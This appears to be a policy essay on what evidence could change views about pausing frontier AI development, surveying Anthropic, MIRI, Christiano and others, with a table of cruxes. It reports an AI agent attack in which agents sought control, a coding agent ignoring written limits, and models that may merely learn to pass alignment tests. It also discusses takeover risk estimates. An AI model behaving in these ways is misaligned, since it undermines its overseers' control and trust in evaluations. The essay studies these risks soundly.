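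Pace's last story is about an employee of a company that works on AI safety. The company decides to build a doomsday device, as its competitor is doing, because it thinks its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. The employee can stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Nearly everyone would quit, but largely because of how the story is worded. A doomsday device has no use except to kill, and "slightly smarter" means that R2 − R1 is close to zero. Someone who thinks that AI could cure most diseases, and that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, would describe the same choice differently. But someone who accepts Pace's description doesn't need to estimate d before resigning.

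## What evidence would change each side's mind

In his November essay, Amodei says he believes people can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say there what would change Anthropic's mind, and the company does not appear to have said elsewhere. Most of its critics are no more specific about what would reassure them.

### What people say would move them

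Anthropic has come close a few times to saying what evidence would change its mind. In 2023 it promised to sound the alarm if alignment proved nearly impossible, but it didn't say what result would show this. The RSP's numerical test measures how much AI has sped up research, not whether the models are safe. The nearest deadline is January 2027, when the company will judge whether its safety and security work is good enough to start pretraining its next model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as good enough.

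Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic evidently does not consider this a reason to stop. Amodei presumably thinks a plan can still be found. To change his mind, he would then need evidence that none can be, which is much harder to get than evidence that none exists yet.

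His promise is also hard to reconcile with the RSP. It has no condition about rivals, whereas under the current policy Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead. The two are consistent only if believing that nobody can build AI safely goes much further than believing that Anthropic's next model is dangerous. So Anthropic might have to accept something like MIRI's view before the promise took effect.

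A promise tied to a specific result would be more useful. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop if two successive models pass all its alignment tests and then show the same serious fault in real use. One model, Mythos 5, has already passed the tests and then shown a serious fault in real use.

MIRI says its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, and it ties the danger to how little researchers now understand about AI. Better understanding should therefore change its mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have named an experiment that would show researchers understood enough. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest. It suggests a years-long record of solved problems as a condition for ending a halt, but nobody can produce that record during 2027.

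PauseAI US wants a pause until it is safe to proceed, which leaves open who would judge that and how. Habryka's two objections to Alexander's plan suggest what would change his mind. A lead of many years would answer his objection about time, but no experiment would answer his objection that one group should not risk everything on its own judgement.

The AI Futures Project is the most definite of the critics, but Lifland's condition for resuming development is political, namely the failure of talks with China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also ties his hopes to politics. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, he puts the odds of a good future that includes international coordination and hardware that can verify agreements at roughly 25 to 30 per cent. A working agreement of that kind should make him considerably more hopeful, even if researchers had learned nothing new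 about alignment.

Arnold and Hatfield-Dodds got furthest on this question by agreeing that a 15 per cent chance of needing a very long pause would be decisive, but they did not settle what evidence would change either man's estimate of that chance. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, Arnold says experiments should aim at a deep understanding of AI systems and that Anthropic's don't seem to. He asks himself what the right experiments would be and answers, "I don't really know".

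### People who have changed their minds

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, but by September 2026 the attack on Hugging Face had helped persuade him to slow down. His other reason, he writes, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He wanted more time, but he still believed that careful developers can succeed.

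Paul Christiano changed his mind more. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment at OpenAI, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20 per cent (Al-Sibai, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*). He had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. But in September 2026, as he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit board, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

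In November, Christiano told Patel in a podcast interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers didn't slow down. In a series of lectures that appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he called the chance of a takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 one, which had no deadline and did not assume the fastest possible development.

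Christiano says he was most obviously wrong about the speed of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him on what changed his mind that autumn. AI systems had performed very well on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR suggested that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Christiano argued that AI had driven more advances in mathematics in October alone than the previous decade had seen. He called this a warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

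He seems to have changed his mind less about why AI might turn on its makers. Mowshowitz finds his account, apart from the timing, remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016. Mowshowitz also thinks people should have expected what METR reported. Somebody who already believed the trends had little reason to change their mind when the report came out.

Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a very powerful model during an intelligence explosion, and the company that built it could no longer slow down even if it saw the model going wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying of the algorithm work, "I think they should stop that right now." Anthropic's six-week delay has a similar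 aim, but it allows much of the research that Christiano wants to stop. One advantage of his condition is that outsiders could test it, for instance by hiring experts to try to steal the weights.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had given up a reason to exaggerate the importance of Anthropic's work.

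Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon and still works at Anthropic, gave the estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade that became attached to the story. The two seem to agree about the danger but to have reached opposite decisions about whether to stay. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, though not fake. He said researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. His own decision probably depended on whether a competitor would take the place of a company that stopped, or on whether companies have the right to decide. Neither question depends on a new discovery about models, so a better alignment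 result might not have kept him.

People have also moved towards Anthropic, though less dramatically. Arnold wrote two essays partly to slow the company's hiring, and he admits they failed. After years of arguing with its employees, he came to think its leaders are reasonably earnest within their own view of the world. He was also pleasantly surprised by how far Amodei seems to run the company according to Amodei's own thinking, but he still thinks the strategy is wrong. Lifland called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed with it on state law and liability, though both kept their main objections.

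These cases are a biased sample, because resignations make news and employees who study the same evidence and stay usually don't. They still suggest that evidence about the speed of AI progress changes minds more easily than evidence about alignment. Amodei and Christiano could both see progress accelerating, but nobody has had as clear a sign that alignment is easier or harder than they thought.

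### Observations that could still move people

| Crux | What people could observe | Which way it moves the estimate | When | How people could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard alignment is | One method keeps working on several successive models, including on tests its developers never saw | Slightly towards Anthropic; a failure moves it further towards MIRI | During 2027, if new models keep coming every few months | The method may only have taught models to pass the tests |
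| Whether AI can do alignment research | New models work as well on safety tasks as on matched capabilities tasks | Towards Anthropic; a widening gap moves it towards MIRI | With each new model | Models may recognise the test, or may disagree with the graders |
| Whether people could recover from a larger Hugging Face attack | Companies stage such an attack and try to regain control | Towards Amodei if they regain it quickly; towards Christiano if they can't | Whenever a company agrees to try | Staged agents may be weaker, or less determined, than real ones |
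| Whether Anthropic reports honestly | Embedded evaluators publish a damaging finding, and Anthropic acts on it | Towards trusting the company | Probably 2027 | An honest company may still be unable to align its models |
| Whether rivals follow | OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period before any law requires it | Towards Anthropic having influence | 2027 | They may be reacting to an incident or to regulators |
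| Whether Anthropic would use a lead | It extends its delay while a rival releases a better model | Strongly towards Anthropic | From January 2027 | A shortage of chips or a technical fault could cause the same delay |
| Whether the waiting period works | Researchers find a fault in the 14 days and hold the model back | Towards Anthropic | With its next frontier model | Finding nothing may mean that two weeks is too short |
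| What happens if one company stops | A leading company pauses for months, and a rival joins it or doesn't | Towards the critics if a rival joins; towards Anthropic if none does | Only if a company tries it | A rival may pause for its own reasons, or only say that it has |
| Whether a halt is possible | The United States and China agree on a training limit and let each other check it | Towards MIRI and the AI Futures Project | Not before the talks get much further | A limit that neither country wanted to exceed proves little |

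People would probably read too much into a method that keeps working, because both sides expect many methods to work on models too weak to overpower anyone. Suppose a method has a 95 per cent chance of working on each new model if Anthropic's account is right, and an 85 per cent chance if MIRI's is. Someone undecided between the two who sees it work on four models in a row should be only 61 per cent confident in Anthropic's account. If it fails on the first model, they should be 75 per cent confident in MIRI's. Success would be much stronger evidence if MIRI had said in advance which model it expected the method to fail on. Researchers could also predict in detail how a stronger model will behave and then check whether they were right, which would be closer to the understanding Arnold wants.

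Whether AI can do safety research can already be partly tested, but the results are hard to interpret. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures models' judgement about AI safety research. According to Mowshowitz, once a shortcut is removed, newer models score lower, especially OpenAI's, and eventually fall below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. That is plausible, because a model with no judgement should score at about chance, so one that scores below it must be disagreeing with the answers fairly consistently. The disagreement would still be a problem for a company that wants models to choose its safety experiments.

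The row about recovery comes from Christiano's argument that if much more capable agents did what OpenAI's agents did in July, people might find it hard to recover. Mowshowitz thinks this is a key crux for many people, and he suspects they don't believe it. He lists several ways such an attack might end better, such as the AI getting the score it was seeking and not pursuing further control, or people noticing in time. Experiments could show which of these endings are common with today's agents, but they would provide less evidence about a system that could foresee the company's response.

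A damaging report from an embedded evaluator, if Anthropic allows it to be published, should change people's minds more than a clean one. Both sides expect a clean report, so it would mainly confirm that the company described its models accurately. A damaging report would show whether Anthropic tolerates embarrassment and changes something in response.

The 14-day waiting period is partly meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Anthropic could publish what its researchers learned in that time and whether they ever needed longer. Tech Trenches, whose author uses coding agents daily, compares the wait to a written instruction that an agent can ignore, as one of his did twice. He trusts only limits that software enforces. If Anthropic blocked its capabilities teams from running the new model for two weeks, an evaluator could check the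 access records to confirm that they had waited.

A delay is convincing evidence that Anthropic cares about safety when it would be hard to explain any other way. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, finds readings of Amodei's September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the share listing to a plan that is nowhere near enough. The six-week delay is open to the same range of readings, since a company that cared about safety and one that cared about its image could both have accepted it. A delay that lost Anthropic first place for several months would be much harder to dismiss as publicity, and it would be more convincing still if Anthropic published beforehand what it was waiting for.

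A verified limit on training would greatly weaken Amodei's claims that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If he still opposed a halt, that would show that his other reason, the benefits of AI, had played a larger part in his position. If China refused inspections after a serious offer, Lifland would have to accept, by his own rule, that development must resume. A limit agreed without Anthropic's help would matter little to the narrower question of whether the company should stop alone.

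### How people could misread a quiet 2027

If 2027 passes without superintelligence or a takeover, many people will probably say the warnings have been proved wrong. Mowshowitz expects this and says some people are already preparing to say so. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

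Someone who gives equal weight to Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic's 2 per cent should become less confident in Christiano's forecast if the year passes without it. Their confidence that he is right should fall from 50 to 40 per cent. A year without a takeover is weaker evidence. If the sceptic thought a takeover impossible, confidence in Christiano's 10 per cent estimate would fall only from 50 to 47 per cent.

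Christiano also made his one-in-three forecast on the assumption that developers would not slow down. If they do, a year without a disaster would be even weaker evidence about whether he was right, because it would be hard to tell whether the slowdown had prevented a disaster or the alarm had been false. Watching whether AI research keeps accelerating would be a better way to learn from 2027.

### What nobody can observe in time

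Some of these questions could be settled by the end of 2027, when outsiders should know whether evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, whether Anthropic kept its own waiting period, and whether rivals copied it. But these are mostly about companies' conduct, and reassuring answers to all of them would not satisfy anyone who objects that nobody can align a superintelligence.

People can't observe how superhuman systems behave until one exists, and on MIRI's account that would be too late. Experiments on weaker models give some evidence but can't settle the question. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, companies and governments may face the decision within months, while still disagreeing about as much as they do now over how hard alignment is.

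People can find out how rivals would respond to a leading company's pause only if a company tries one. A pause would probably have much effect only the first time a company tried it, which is a reason to wait until the evidence is more alarming. But an early pause would show Anthropic how its rivals respond while its models are still too weak to overpower anyone, so if it misjudged the response, it would lose a few months' ground to them.
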